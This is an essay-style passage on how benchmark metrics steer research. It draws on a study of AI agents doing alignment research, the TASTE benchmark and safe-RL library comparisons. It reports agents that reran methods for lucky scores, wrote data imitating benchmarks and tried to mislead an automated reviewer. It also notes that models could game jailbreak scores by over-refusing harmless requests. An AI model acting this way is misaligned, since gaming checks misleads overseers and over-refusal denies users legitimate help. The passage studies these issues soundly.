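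The 2025 review *Measuring what matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks, meaning whether each one measures the quality it is named after. Working with 29 expert reviewers, they found that many had weaknesses in how they define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. This supports the claim that default metrics often miss what people care about. The review didn't examine how researchers used the benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that they followed those metrics.

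### When AI agents do the research

Nobody can rerun a human research field with a different metric, but AI agents can repeat the same research project many times. This makes the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues unusually relevant, although they designed it to test whether agents can do alignment research at all.

They chose ten alignment failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It could also read what the other four had tried. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated

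share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of the untrained model and 1 is a perfect score. The total was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the n-th root of the product of n numbers.

The way results are averaged across benchmarks can decide which method wins. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. One that closes 40% of the gap on all three has 40% by either measure. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean so that the agents would have to improve on every benchmark.

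The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Petri results also improved as the benchmark scores rose, whereas a strong Goodhart effect would have made them worse. This is encouraging, but each project lasted two days at most, and the agents might find more ways to exploit the benchmarks if given longer.

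When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their gains didn't generalise. This is the most direct evidence that a metric steers research, because the experimenters changed the score and the research came out differently. However, these were AI agents with an explicit target, and human researchers also consider their reputations, tastes and colleagues.

The best agent methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which humans had proposed any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours and couldn't test or revise their proposals, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly due to luck.

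The agents' methods became very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature on each failure. The agents were able to change approach, and did so on two other failures when another method scored better.

In two further runs, the agents could train only methods that a judge rated as surprising:

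| Failure | Benchmark score against the usual run | Petri audit against the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | better | worse |
| Power seeking | about the same | much better |

On sycophancy, the surprising method won on the benchmarks but lost in the audit. On power seeking, its advantage appeared only in the audit. The ordinary search had missed a method that was much better on another measure. This fits the argument about neglected methods, but with only one run per failure, the results may also be due to chance.

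Some agents tried to raise the score without improving the method. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky result. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer (some cases fit more than one description). Only lucky reruns helped, and just one reached the top three for the failure it targeted. Human researchers can also rerun an experiment until the result looks good, usually without a monitor reading their notes.

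The score also determined which side effects could disqualify a method. In the main experiments, the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, maths or instruction following. In the runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that increased over-refusal. Without that check, an agent working on jailbreaks could improve its score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, as long as the model still passed the other tests.

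### Problems without a score

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If these prices are typical, problems with a good benchmark become much cheaper to work on, while the rest still need human researchers. They point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, because each test takes so long. Automation could therefore widen the gap in progress between measured and unmeasured problems, even if every benchmark were perfect.

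Choosing what to work on is itself hard to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good AI safety proposal from a weaker one. Experienced researchers rated model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different ratings, using only ratings the researchers were highly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Almost all the other models did about as well as guessing.

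The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so their exact order means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

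In TASTE, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before their discussions. Discussion and the confidence filter raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in rating raised it to 77%. This is a sensible way to turn judgment into a test with reliable answers, but it leaves out the proposals that experts can't agree on. An agent trained to do well on TASTE would learn to recognise clear cases, but a field's most important choices may be among the disputed ones.

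*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if agents do this kind of work anyway, their results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent sabotages the research. People would then be confident in an unsafe system, which is worse than knowing that the research had failed. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using benchmarks to decide which method works, but an error in a benchmark could also go unnoticed.

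### The case for a shared metric

Without a shared metric, it would be hard to tell whether two papers disagree because of their methods, their code or their measurements. Ji and colleagues compared different implementations of the same algorithms on the same ten tasks, with the same cost limit. On one task, where a wheeled robot presses buttons, the original FOCOPS implementation had a cost of about 6 times the limit, while their own had a cost of 1.2 times the limit and a much lower reward.

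The same comparison illustrates the danger of having too many metrics. Ji and colleagues sum up each program by its average reward divided by its average cost. Their own library, SafePO, comes first on this ratio for all four algorithms. Their published results also allow a count of the tasks on which each program stayed within the limit:

| Algorithm | Ratio, SafePO | Ratio, best other program | Tasks within limit, SafePO | Tasks within limit, best other program |
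|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | **0.56** | 0.27 | **6** | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | **0.51** | 0.46 | 5 | **8** |
| PPO-Lagrangian | **0.64** | 0.41 | 7 | **8** |
| FOCOPS | **0.52** | 0.39 | **6** | **6** |

SafePO leads only for CPO if we count the tasks within the cost limit. The ratio also rewards reducing a cost that is already within the limit, although Ji and colleagues treat lower costs as better only above the limit. Nothing suggests that they chose the ratio because it favored SafePO, and they published the figures that make this check possible. But an author who can choose among several reasonable summaries can usually find a flattering one, and a strong default metric makes that harder.

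A shared metric has benefits even if it is somewhat wrong. Whether those benefits outweigh the harm depends on how wrong it is and whether researchers also report other metrics. CRAX and CSPO both add measures of what happened during training, which suggests that a default metric doesn't have to replace others.

### Fixing the metric in advance or letting outsiders choose it

A researcher who names the metric before running the experiment can't later pick whichever one makes the results look best. Chen and colleagues applied a similar rule to methods. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and the system froze the paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent couldn't invent a new justification later. This didn't stop agents from resubmitting an unchanged method, so an experiment plan should also state the number of runs.

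Fixing the metric in advance takes little effort, but developers usually know what their method is good at and can still choose a metric that favors it. Belouadah and colleagues could have announced their recovery metrics before the experiments, and CSPO would have done just as well on them. Training runs are also private, so readers can't easily check that the metric was chosen before the results were known.

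Letting outsiders choose the metric closes that gap. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents had no role in choosing the benchmarks. In driving, the insurers' institute likewise made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. However, outsiders may know less about the system and can choose a poor metric.

Having outsiders choose the metric doesn't stop it from steering research either. Ray and colleagues chose the limit of 25, so everyone else who used it was already working to an outsider's choice. Outsiders would have to keep part of the test secret until the methods were finished, or change the test from time to time, to reduce steering. A reasonable compromise is to keep the shared metric for comparison and add a hidden one that developers can't optimize for.

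Hidden tests become less independent as researchers use them, though. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed Petri as a further check. In a later experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 with Petri as the target, which meant Petri could no longer serve as the independent test. The resulting model scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%, with only about 2,400 training examples.
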